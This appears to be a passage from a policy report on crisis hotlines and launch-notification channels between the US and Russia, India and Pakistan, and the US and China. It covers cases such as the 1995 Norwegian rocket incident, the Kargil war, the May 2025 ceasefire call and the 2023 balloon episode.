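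The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By 2012 it was handling more than 7,000 notifications a year from all its partners, or roughly 15,000 messages between governments. The table shows later counts of incoming and outgoing notifications combined, excluding a few cyber messages. Daniel supplied the figures to Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

| Agreement | Subject | 2017 | 2022 |
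|---|---|---|---|
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 2,207 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document | Military forces and activities in Europe | 1,643 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Major conventional weapons | 1,191 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 1,001 | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 132 | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space launches | 46 | 180 |
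| Two treaties on nuclear explosions | Underground explosions | 16 | 16 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 12 | – |
| Service and miscellaneous | Maintenance and other messages | 10 | 12 |

The total fell from about 6,300 to about 5,000, mainly because messages under the Open Skies Treaty stopped after 2020. Much of the traffic had little to do with the risk of nuclear war between Washington and Moscow. The Vienna Document and the treaty on conventional forces, for example, involve many European governments. The figures do not list the 1988 launch agreement separately, so they do not show how many notices concerned missile tests.

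Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that a large number of messages does not prove that the centers reduce nuclear risk, but they argue that it shows the channel is predictable, reliable and quick. The number of messages is better evidence of predictability and reliability than of speed, because it does not show how long each message took to reach someone who needed it.

#### September 11, 2001

The best-known message sent through the centers was one that no treaty required. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3. A military link between the Pentagon and Moscow was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction center to tell the Russians about the new alert level, adding, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

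Washington had used the same alert level to frighten the Soviets in October 1973, but in 2001 it wanted to reassure the Russians. The center let Washington explain the alert while President Putin could not get through to President Bush. Nothing suggests that Russia was preparing to respond with force. Putin was the first foreign leader to call Bush and offer help, so the message probably prevented some worry rather than a confrontation.

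### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

A notice is useful only if the receiving government passes it to the right people. In 1995 Norwegian scientists planned to launch a Black Brant XII, a research rocket, and notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, as they had done before. The notice never reached the Ministry of Defense, and the reason is still unknown. Russia's early warning crews therefore did not expect the rocket, and Russian officers mistook it for an attack with missiles from American submarines.

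Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and that he and his top commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases," the portable equipment for authorizing a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the world's closest nuclear calls.

Norway had given proper notice, so the failure was inside the Russian government. The 1988 launch agreement did not apply because it covers only American and Russian long-range missiles. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that if the Norwegians had sent their notice through the Russian risk reduction center, it would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the center is part of the Ministry of Defense, so the notice would not have had to pass between ministries. But the center's staff would still have had to get it to the warning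 crews, and since nobody knows why the original notice failed to reach them, it is hard to be sure that this one would have.

The American arrangement has a similar weak point. Its center is in the State Department, but the officers who watch for missiles are in the military, so the cable from the center's watch officer to the Pentagon is as important as the link to Moscow.

### The joint warning center that never opened

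The rocket incident increased interest in a more ambitious plan, and in September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information from their early warning systems to reduce the danger that a false alarm would lead one side to launch missiles. In June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, with another 62 Russians as support staff.

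The risk reduction centers pass on what a government says it is about to do. The joint center would also have shown each side what the other's satellites and radars had detected. For each missile, the staff would have exchanged the time and area of launch, the missile's general type and direction, and the expected time and place of impact.

The plan had three phases. The first was to cover American and Russian long-range missiles, and the second was to add all ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 kilometers or a peak altitude above 500 kilometers. The third was to lower the range threshold to 500 kilometers. The two sides would also have exchanged some information about other countries' launches.

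A worried Russian officer could then have asked an American at the next desk what the American sensors showed. The answer would have come faster than a message between capitals and been harder to fake than a written assurance, because both sides would have been tracking the same object. It would not have been completely trustworthy, since an attacker could have withheld or altered its data when the other side most needed it.

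A second memorandum, signed in December 2000, called for notices before and after most ballistic missile launches and all space launches. A government would have had to announce a launch window at least 24 hours before it opened and report what it had launched within 48 hours of the launch.

Talks on carrying out both memorandums stalled in 2001. The new president, George W. Bush, gave priority to missile defense, and the negotiators could not agree on funding, taxes or liability for damage. Russia then refused to put the wider notices into effect while the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defenses in Europe. Negotiations resumed under President Obama but made little progress, and the two governments gave them up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

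The delay also held back the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 under which many countries announce missile and space launches to one another. The United States held off sending its notices while it waited for the joint center. Russia started sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining in part that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

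NATO and Russia did build a smaller system for sharing live data. Their Cooperative Airspace Initiative combined information from stations in Norway, Turkey and Russia so that centers in Warsaw and Moscow could follow the same aircraft. Its main purpose was to deal with hijacked airliners, and the two sides practiced this together between 2011 and 2013. They abandoned it in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Pacific Forum concludes that modest agreements with clear terms have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have tended to fail. The airspace system supports that view, because it worked technically but did not survive the break between Russia and NATO.

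### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. It also required many more notices than the launch agreement. Each side had to report through the centers when one of its missiles left the factory for deployment or left a base for maintenance. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the treaty.

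In February 2023 Putin announced Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports that he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to bring about Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. Russia said it would respect the treaty's limits but stop exchanging data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and kept sending its notices until June, hoping Russia would resume.

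New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its limits after that date. Washington had not responded when the treaty ended, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

Without the Russian notices, the United States knows less precisely what forces Russia has. The State Department judged that the number of deployed Russian warheads "likely exceeded" the treaty's limits at the end of 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. The department had high confidence only that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

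#### Which notices still flow

Launch notices continued after New START was suspended and after it expired because they rest on a separate agreement. In May 1988 negotiators took launch notification out of the talks on the first strategic arms reduction treaty and made it an agreement of its own, with no end date. They later did the same with the rule on notice of exercises. In a 2025 report quoted by Pacific Forum, the State Department said that both agreements "remain in force independent of New START."

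Both governments have publicly confirmed that they still use the launch agreement. When a journalist asked in March 2026 whether Washington had given notice of a Minuteman III missile test, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov replied that the agreement "is working," according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). In May, SpaceWar reported that the Kremlin said it had notified Washington before testing its large new Sarmat missile. In November, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Russian officials had restated their commitment to launch notices.

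There is less evidence about exercise notices. The agreement remains in force and neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking it, but this does not prove that every notice arrives.

Russia has also sent a launch notice that the 1988 agreement did not require. The agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. On November 21, 2024, Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Its risk reduction center sent Washington an automated warning 30 minutes before the launch, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. The Pentagon confirmed that the warning had come "through nuclear risk reduction channels," according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro*.

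Thirty minutes' notice is far less than the day required for a long-range test, but American officers still learned that a launch was coming before their sensors detected it. Ukraine had very little time to act on any warning Washington passed on. The message also shows that Moscow was willing to use the centers while attacking a country the United States was arming. Neither government wanted the Americans to mistake this missile for an attack on the United States.

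Governments sometimes reduce the risk of a misunderstanding by postponing a launch instead of announcing it. When Putin ordered a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States postponed a long-range missile test and left its own alert level unchanged. A notice could have explained the test, but postponing it removed any chance that Russia would misread it.

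Efforts to bring more countries into such arrangements have made little progress. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), delivered in Geneva on August 11, urged all relevant countries to give advance notice of long-range missile and space launches and criticized recent tests in the Pacific. Later that month, the Russian foreign ministry dismissed American calls for launch notices and said Russia did not consider itself an addressee, as reported in Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Russia already has a launch-notice agreement with the United States, so this response need not mean that it is turning against such notices.

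### Military lines over Syria and Ukraine

Military officers need to reach each other directly when two pilots are about to meet in the same airspace, because a notice that arrives a day ahead is no use to the pilots.

The American and Soviet navies had worked out rules for close encounters in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Soviet ships had been harassing American vessels, sometimes by bumping them or shining lights at the bridge, and the Americans had behaved badly too. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS Essex off Norway. The agreement banned certain maneuvers, gave ships signals for dangerous situations, and required an annual meeting to review problems. The navies negotiated it and run it themselves, and Pacific Forum suggests that this is why it has lasted.

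#### Syria

Washington and Moscow made a similar arrangement for aircraft in October 2015, soon after Russia began military operations to support the Syrian government. They signed a memorandum on preventing air incidents, and officers at the two countries' air operations centers talked over a deconfliction line. They used it often, up to a dozen times a day by Miller's account, because it dealt with ordinary problems, such as two flights whose paths would otherwise cross.

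The officers could settle these problems without agreeing about the future of Syria because both air forces wanted to avoid a collision or an accidental attack. Russia suspended the memorandum in June 2017, but the two sides soon began using it again. The suspension was a protest, but the longer it lasted, the more it endangered Russia's own pilots.

The line was much less useful when the two sides wanted the same ground. In the deadly clash near Khasham that Steins describes, the Russian warning and the American refusal to leave both got through, and Russia attacked anyway. Moving a flight to another altitude is a small concession, but at Khasham either the Americans had to give up their position or the Russians had to call off their attack, and the officers on the telephone could not force either side to do so.

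#### Ukraine

In the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Russia set up a deconfliction line to keep the war from spreading by accident. It connected US European Command, which directs American forces in Europe, with the Russian Ministry of Defense. American pilots were not flying combat missions over Ukraine, so the two militaries had fewer daily flights to coordinate than in Syria. The line was mainly for less common problems, such as a missile or an aircraft straying toward NATO territory.

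Brookings' *Putin just tested a new long-range missile. What does that mean?* argues that adversaries should set up such channels in peacetime, so they have something to build on in a crisis. The lines over Syria and Ukraine show that adversaries can also create one after fighting has started, at least if both sides fear being drawn in. But a line between two commands is a poor substitute for regular contact between their commanders. Senior commanders stopped talking in 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, and European Command announced only in February 2026, on the day New START expired, that the two countries would restore that contact.

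### Whether the leaders' hotline is in use

Officials have said more publicly about whether the leaders' hotline is ready than about whether anyone has used it. In 2023 Ryabkov said that Moscow and Washington periodically tested "all corresponding communication channels," but he did not list them. In 2026 Russian officials restated their commitment to communication in a nuclear crisis.

In DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), the historian Bernd Greiner said "We don't know" whether the leaders had used the hotline since the invasion, because governments do not disclose this kind of communication. Presidents Biden and Putin had spoken by telephone a few times, but those calls are not evidence that either sent a message over the hotline. Greiner was more worried about the two countries' diplomats and armed forces, who he said had almost stopped talking to each other.

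## India and Pakistan, 1971 to 2026

India and Pakistan share a disputed frontier, and their armies have often fired across it. The link they use most connects their army headquarters, because news of a stray patrol or shelling has to reach an officer who can order soldiers to stop. The two countries set it up after the war of December 1971, during which Nixon sent his hotline message to Brezhnev. They later added links between political leaders and between diplomats, which they have used much less.

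### The links and the agreements

The army link is the DGMO line, named after the two Directors General of Military Operations, who plan and run their armies' operations and brief their army chiefs. Kanwal dates the line to December 1971. *Hotline Communication* (Singh, 2014) says the armies used it only occasionally until December 1990, when they agreed to speak every week. That may be why Nukta, a news site, says the two countries established it in 1990.

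| Link | Who speaks | Start | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGMO line | The two DGMOs | 1971, weekly since December 1990 | Regular |
| Local lines | Commanders along the frontier | – | Border crossings, disaster relief |
| Prime ministers' line | The two prime ministers | 1989, revived in 1990 and 1997 | Rare |
| Foreign secretaries' line | The top officials of the foreign ministries | Agreed in 2004 | None known in the 2022 missile accident |
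| Counterterrorism line | India's home secretary and Pakistan's interior secretary | Announced in 2011 | – |

Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto opened the prime ministers' line in 1989, but it soon fell into disuse. Their successors revived it twice. In June 1997 I. K. Gujral and Nawaz Sharif used it just before talks between their officials to repeat their commitment to dialogue (Khoja 1998). In October 1998 Atal Bihari Vajpayee called Sharif about resuming talks between officials. On both occasions the leaders already wanted better relations.

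The hotline between the foreign secretaries came out of a dialogue that began in 2004. It was meant to prevent misunderstandings that could lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan had fought at Kargil in 1999, and in 2001 and 2002 their forces were on high alert for nearly six months. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* describes how these crises exposed the weakness of an earlier memorandum on nuclear risks, signed at Lahore only months before Kargil. Specialists disagree about whom the hotline connects. Sethi (2024), in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*, describes it as a line between foreign ministers, and Davinder Singh describes it as one between their deputies.

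The two governments have also agreed to send each other certain information whether or not there is a crisis. In December 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities (Newbill 1998, *English Media Commentary in India and Pakistan on Confidence-Building Measures, 1990–1997*). They exchange lists of these facilities so that each knows which sites to spare. The Stimson Center's *South Asia Confidence-Building Measures (CBM) Timeline* records one such exchange on January 1, 2017. Since 2005 they have also had to notify each other before ballistic missile tests, under a standing rule like the one for American and Russian launches. The rule does not cover cruise missiles.

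### The Tuesday call

The Indian end of the DGMO line is a telephone in South Block, a government building in New Delhi. Officials told Rahul Singh (2025), a Hindustan Times reporter, that a major or lieutenant colonel always attends it. When the officer picks up the receiver, a telephone rings 700 kilometers away at the Pakistani army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and a duty officer answers.

According to Open's *The All-Weather Hotline*, the scheduled call is on Tuesdays at 10 a.m., or the next day if Tuesday is a public holiday. Most of the discussion is about activity along the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir. Either side can also call at any other time.

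Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025) says the line was modeled on the one between Moscow and Washington. Unlike users of the Moscow-Washington line, the Indian and Pakistani officers speak instead of typing and do not need interpreters. They also talk when nothing is wrong, so a call does not itself signal an emergency.

This helps explain why the call has survived crises in which the two governments would not speak to each other. A prime minister who telephones a rival after a terrorist attack may look weak at home, but few voters notice a routine call between two generals. Both armies also benefit from it. Sethi writes that they have often doubted what the other side tells them, but that the habit of talking has built some confidence. Lieutenant General Vinod Bhatia, a former Indian DGMO, told Open, "Their perspective has to be known to us and ours to them."

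The directors general of military operations (DGMOs) still depend on their governments. In 2013 fighting along the Line of Control was the worst in ten years, and the DGMOs held several rounds of talks over the hotline. They met in person only after their prime ministers had agreed in New York that they should. On December 24, in the first meeting between the two countries' DGMOs in 14 years, India's DGMO, Vinod Bhatia, crossed to Wagah in Pakistan to see his counterpart, Aamer Riaz, and they agreed to maintain the ceasefire.

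The 2003 ceasefire did not last. On May 29, 2018, after a call from Pakistan's DGMO, the two sides promised to carry out the 2003 understanding "in letter and spirit," according to Aviation & Defence Universe (2018). In February 2021 they again promised strict observance, in a joint statement quoted in CLAWS's *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025). The 2021 ceasefire was still holding when Sethi wrote three years later. The hotline lets the two armies agree quickly on when to stop firing, but whether they resume depends mostly on politics.

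### Exercises that looked like attacks

#### 1986 and 1987

In the winter of 1986–87 India held Brasstacks, the largest military exercise in its history. Its final phase was to simulate a war with Pakistan over an area of about 160 by 240 kilometers along the border. According to Business Today (2026), India's director general of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that troops would move to Rajasthan, the Indian desert state where the exercise took place. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi gave Pakistan's prime minister a similar assurance at a regional summit in November 1986.

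Pakistan was not reassured, because the Indian forces were large, were 35 to 50 miles from the border, and stayed for a long time. A review of Bajpai, Chari, Cheema and colleagues' *Brasstacks and Beyond* (1995) also attributes Pakistan's belief that India was trying to provoke an attack so that it could retaliate massively to a lack of communication. Pakistan moved its own forces up to the border.

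Davinder Singh lists 1987 as a crisis in which the armies did not use the DGMO line. India did give notice, but Singh could still be right if the DGMOs stopped talking once the alarm began. The notice was weak evidence of peaceful intent, because an army preparing an attack could have sent it too.

American diplomats carried reassurance between the two sides. One recalls, in interviews published by ADST (2017), an oral history association, that Washington could not share its pictures of the troops, but its ambassadors gave both governments oral statements. Officials from the region later said this had helped. A Pakistani delegation then negotiated a gradual withdrawal with the Indians. Washington was probably easier to believe because it could observe both armies and was not planning to attack either.

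#### 1990

The DGMO line worked better three years later, when an uprising in Kashmir had raised tensions again. In February 1990 the Indian army sent two newly equipped tank units to train at the Mahajan firing range in Rajasthan. Remembering Brasstacks, Pakistani officers wondered whether the tanks were there for another huge exercise or for an attack. In April Pakistan's army chief, General Aslam Beg, told his commanders that India had a strike force of about 100,000 men within fifty miles of the border.

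The Pakistanis asked about the tanks over the hotline, and the Indians explained that this was their annual armor training. *Perception, Politics and Security in South Asia* (Chari, Cheema and Cohen, 2003) reports a very senior Pakistani military official as saying that the alarm bells then stopped ringing. Davinder Singh says the line went unused in this crisis too, but Chari and colleagues interviewed participants on both sides, and the official who credited the call came from the side that needed reassuring. This is some of the best evidence that a call between India and Pakistan calmed a fear of attack, although the official is anonymous and spoke years later.

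The Indian explanation could also be checked. To attack across the desert, the tanks would have had to cross a canal, which required bridging equipment and large stocks of ammunition. An American military attaché who toured the area found that India had not opened its forward air bases or moved its strike corps.

The call did not end the wider crisis. India's army and its intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Pakistan's strike forces had moved, and the prime minister's office decided to assume the worst. On April 14 Prime Minister V. P. Singh told reporters that Pakistan was preparing to attack. He said he would not have needed to warn Pakistan publicly if anyone there had been in control. The two prime ministers had their own hotline by then, but it was of little use to Singh because he doubted that his counterpart was in charge.

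In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to urge restraint on India and Pakistan. Later that month India proposed more contact between commanders and an exchange of information about exercises. The two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) began weekly calls in December. A 1991 agreement requires 15 to 90 days' notice of major exercises, which gives each side time to ask questions before troops move.

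### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999 India discovered that Pakistani forces had occupied positions on its side of the Line of Control near Kargil. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. The fighting lasted until July, and the two countries' Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) spoke every Tuesday throughout.

General V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, describes these calls in a memoir that both Open and Sethi draw on. India deliberately kept the line open, and the army informed the responsible cabinet committee. At first the Pakistani side claimed to know nothing about the intrusion. After India began using air power, the Pakistanis said they wanted to defuse the situation. Malik thought the calls gave him insight into Pakistani thinking, though he believed the early denials were false.

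Vajpayee also called Sharif more than once on the prime ministers' line early in the conflict. Nothing suggests that these calls changed Pakistani policy.

The DGMO line was most useful once Pakistan had decided to withdraw. A withdrawal under fire is dangerous because each army may mistake the other's movements for a new attack. A day after Vajpayee told Malik of Pakistan's decision, Pakistan's DGMO, Tauqir Zia, called his Indian counterpart, Nirmal Chander Vij. They arranged to meet at Attari, on the Indian side of the border, to work out the details of the withdrawal. The generals also exchanged information about prisoners and the dead.

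Davinder Singh says the hotline was used sporadically at best during Kargil. Malik's account is more convincing because he commanded the Indian army, whose director general of military operations was making the calls, but it gives only the Indian side. He says the hotline helped carry out the decision to withdraw but did not cause it.

### February 2019

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed dozens of Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed a target at Balakot, inside Pakistan, and Pakistan retaliated from the air. Sethi writes that the hotline between the prime ministers was "certainly not used." Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, told India through diplomats that he wanted to speak to his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi.

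Pakistan feared that India was about to launch missiles. Kashmir Observer's *Lessons From A Military Encounter* (2019) says the two countries' intelligence chiefs were in contact but probably could not achieve as much as people with political authority. The newspaper argues that India avoided official contact because talking would have spoiled the political benefit of being seen to punish Pakistan. If so, India's reason for silence was similar to Kissinger's in October 1973, when he wanted the Soviets to worry.

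A call between Khan and Modi might have eased Pakistan's fear of a missile attack, but India may not have wanted to ease it.

### A false caller and a stray missile

#### November 2008

After terrorists attacked Mumbai in November 2008, a hoax caller claiming to represent the Indian government telephoned Pakistan's leadership. In the more familiar account, the caller posed as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and reached President Asif Ali Zardari. Sethi says he posed as India's prime minister and spoke to Pakistan's prime minister. She writes that without predictable procedures for communicating, the situation risked getting out of control.

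Sethi mentions the hoax while discussing the dangers of cyberattacks and artificial intelligence, but the caller needed only a telephone, a plausible voice and a moment when Pakistani leaders expected a hostile call from India.

The DGMO line is much harder to abuse in this way because it connects two particular rooms and nobody can dial into it from outside. Officers who speak every week may also recognize each other's voices. Pakistan could have guarded against the hoax by ending the call and ringing New Delhi back on an established link. An official would have to be willing to do this in the middle of a crisis, putting off someone who claims to be a foreign leader until the callback confirmed his identity. A rule agreed in advance would make that less awkward.

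#### March 2022

In March 2022 a BrahMos cruise missile flew from India into Pakistan after what India called a technical malfunction. As far as is publicly known, neither side used a hotline, and India did not promptly explain what had happened.

No rule clearly required a message, because the duty to announce tests covered ballistic missiles and this was a cruise missile launched by accident. But Sethi is surely right that calling would have been common sense. The governments had agreed on the foreign secretaries' line to deal with this kind of misunderstanding. India could have used it to explain the launch, or Pakistan could have used it to ask what had happened.

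A BrahMos travels at nearly three times the speed of sound, so a warning might not have reached Pakistan's air defense officers before the missile landed. Even then, India could still have told them that the launch was an accident and that no more missiles were coming. The officers would have had to decide whether to believe this, but because India sent no message, they had no explanation to check.

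The two armies had handled an earlier accident much better. On October 23, 2011, an Indian army helicopter strayed over the Line of Control in bad weather, and Pakistan forced it to land at Skardu. The DGMOs talked over the hotline while Indian diplomats approached Pakistan separately. Pakistan accepted that the pilots had made a mistake and let the helicopter and everyone aboard fly home the same day. India had a strong reason to call in 2011 because Pakistan was holding its men. In 2022 it had nothing to get back, and a prompt call would have meant admitting that it had lost control of a missile.

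### The ceasefire call of May 10, 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and Modi gave his military more freedom to decide how to respond. *Why a hotline is needed to help bring India and Pakistan back*, an article published by RNZ, argued for direct communication between the leaders, citing the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries had agreed on such a line in 1989, but their leaders were unwilling to use it.

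On May 7 India launched Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes inside Pakistan, and Pakistan struck back. *Open* called the four days of missile and drone fighting the fiercest conflict between the two countries since 1971. By May 10 Pakistan was reporting Indian missile attacks on three of its air bases.

At 3:35 that afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's DGMO, Major General Kashif Abdullah, spoke to his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai. According to India's foreign ministry, they settled the timing and wording of the ceasefire on the call. Firing was to stop on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m.

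Firing resumed in border areas within hours. India sent a hotline message warning of a "fierce and punitive" response if it happened again, and Open reports that the violations then stopped. The generals spoke again on May 12 and agreed to consider reducing troops near the border. The hotline suited this work because both generals commanded the staffs that would pass on the orders. A ceasefire announced only by politicians could have taken longer to reach the units that were firing.

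#### Who produced the ceasefire

The three governments involved give different accounts of the ceasefire. India says that Pakistan asked for it and that the two armies arranged it themselves. After retiring in 2026, General Anil Chauhan, who headed India's armed forces at the time of the ceasefire, said in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) that India had planned more waves of strikes and wanted to achieve its military objectives before a ceasefire. Another of the newspaper's reports, *'Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…'* (2026), quotes him as saying that India meant to deliver the final strike in any escalation.

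Pakistan's military denied having asked, saying that India had made the first request after its opening strikes and that Pakistan had answered only after retaliating. President Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before either government did and has repeatedly claimed credit for it. Chauhan suggested that Pakistan may have told the Americans about the arrangement, according to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026).

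Each account of the ceasefire suits the government that gives it. India has long insisted on dealing with Pakistan without a mediator, Pakistan has often welcomed outside interest in Kashmir, and an American president benefits from being seen as a peacemaker. But the accounts partly overlap. Chauhan himself said that Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its strikes on India had worked, which is close to Pakistan's claim that it stopped after hitting back. American pressure could also have persuaded Pakistan to make the call, and the two generals could then have settled the terms of the ceasefire alone.

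There is strong public evidence that the DGMO line gave the two armies a fast way to agree on a time to stop fighting, but this evidence does not show why both governments were willing to stop. Because the generals spoke by telephone, the call did not automatically leave both sides with the same written record, as a message on the Moscow–Washington link does. This made it easier for each government to give its own version of events.

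### After the ceasefire

In September 2026 a Pakistani warship collided with an Indian one in the north Arabian Sea. India said the Pakistani ship had approached at high speed and broken the 1991 agreement, which requires the two navies to keep their ships three nautical miles apart. India protested formally, as Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports. India was therefore still treating the agreement, which also contains the rules on notice of exercises, as binding more than a year after the fighting.

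On October 3 each government summoned the other's top diplomat over a shooting at the border the day before. Pakistan said Indian forces had killed two unarmed civilians, and India said the people involved had crossed illegally, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026). The shooting was over by then, and the governments were arguing about blame, which they generally prefer to do in public. That they used diplomats rather than generals therefore doesn't suggest that the military hotline has stopped working.

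## The United States and China, 1998 to 2026

The United States and China have at least as many channels as India and Pakistan, but have had much more trouble using them in emergencies. Indian and Pakistani generals kept up their Tuesday calls throughout the Kargil war, but China has several times suspended military contact or left a call unanswered just after a dangerous incident with the United States.

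### The links

In March 1971, four months before Henry Kissinger's first visit to Beijing, John Holdridge of the National Security Council staff sent him an analysis recommending that Washington propose a hotline to China. Miller quotes its prediction that the Chinese could easily accept one "without encumbering it with extraneous political conditions." The two countries did not set up the line until 1998, and political conditions have been its main weakness.

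| Agreed | Arrangement | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | Presidential line | The American and Chinese leaders | Grave crises |
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Military officers, in regular meetings | Avoiding collisions at sea and in the air |
| November 2007 | Defense telephone link | The two defense ministries | Clearing up military misunderstandings |
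| 2014 | Two memorandums | The two militaries | Notice of major activities, rules for close encounters |
| September 2015 | Further military hotline, rules for aircraft | The two militaries | Reducing accidental escalation |
| November 2015 | Space hotline | Space and military agencies | Possible satellite collisions, close approaches, tests |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Defense officials, in meetings | Deciding how to communicate in a crisis |

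Only some of these arrangements are hotlines. The 1998 consultative agreement provides for meetings at which officers review past encounters, much as the American and Soviet navies did under their 1972 agreement. The non-binding 2014 memorandums cover what ships and aircraft should do when they meet. Crews have only seconds to decide this, which is too little time to settle it by telephone.

China's defense ministry long resisted the defense telephone link. In June 2007 a Chinese general, Zhang Qinsheng, told a security conference in Singapore that China was ready to go ahead. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and his counterpart, Cao Gangchuan, agreed to the link that November, and it opened on April 10, 2008.

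### How a call gets through

A call from the Pentagon goes first to the telecommunications directorate in Zhongnanhai, the compound in central Beijing where the Communist Party's leaders work, rather than directly to a Chinese general. Staff there decide whether to forward it, and can send it to the defense ministry's foreign affairs office or to the headquarters of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

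The PLA answers to the Communist Party, so the officer who takes the call needs political guidance before saying anything of substance. Someone has to decide whether to accept the call, who should take it and what that person may say. The leaders will want to know what happened before they decide what the officer may say, and in the first hours of an incident their own officers may not know. Fortune's 2023 account of slow consultation in Beijing fits this procedure.

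The Chinese procedure has no rule or habit of prompt delivery, unlike the procedures for the Washington–Moscow and India–Pakistan lines. An American call is forwarded only if someone in Beijing decides to forward it, so it can fail without anyone refusing it.

In May 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said that the couple of times Americans had used the hotline, it had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours." Americans could not know from an unanswered call whether Chinese leaders were angry, still deciding, or unaware of the call.

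### When China did not answer

#### Belgrade, 1999

The presidential line was about a year old when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Serbia. The US government said it had hit the building by mistake.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), China suspended crisis communication channels after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, as it had during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and would again after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. A hotline could have quickly delivered the American explanation that the bombing was an accident, but China would still have had reason to doubt it, since a government that had bombed the embassy on purpose would have said the same thing.

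#### The collision off Hainan, 2001

In 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided off the southern Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan with its crew. According to the South China Morning Post, the crisis showed the limits of the consultative agreement, which the two countries had signed in 1998 to avoid such accidents.

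No hotline could have prevented the collision, since the pilots had no time to consult anybody. A call could have helped only afterwards, and by then the two governments did not share an interest in settling the matter quickly. Washington wanted its crew and aircraft back, while Beijing held both and had lost a pilot, so it could wait. China chose to suspend contacts, whereas Pakistan, which held the Indian crew in the 2011 helicopter incident, chose to settle that matter the same day.

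#### The balloon, 2023

In February 2023 an American F-22 shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off the US east coast. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to speak to China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined the call. Military dialogue was slow to recover, according to The Diplomat's *The Resumption of China-US Military Dialogue and the Limits of the Thaw* (2024).

That June, Austin and Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, both attended the annual security conference in Singapore. Austin got only a brief exchange with Li at a dinner, The Express Tribune reported. The hotline came back into use only after President Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2023, nine months after the balloon. On May 31, 2024, Austin met a third Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, for more than an hour. It was the first substantive in-person meeting between the two countries' defense chiefs in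 18 months, according to Teng and Abbugao (2024). Telephone calls between military commanders still had not resumed, but Austin said they would "in the coming months."

The presidents therefore had to repair the relationship before the defense chiefs would talk. A leaders' hotline is supposed to let presidents keep an incident from damaging the whole relationship.

The long silence did no known military harm. The United States had already shot down the balloon, and neither side's forces were about to act on a misunderstanding that a call could have corrected. Beijing risked little by refusing the call, so the episode is only weak evidence of how China would respond if it feared a war within hours. But Americans planning for such a crisis have little reason to count on an answer.

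### Beijing's reasons

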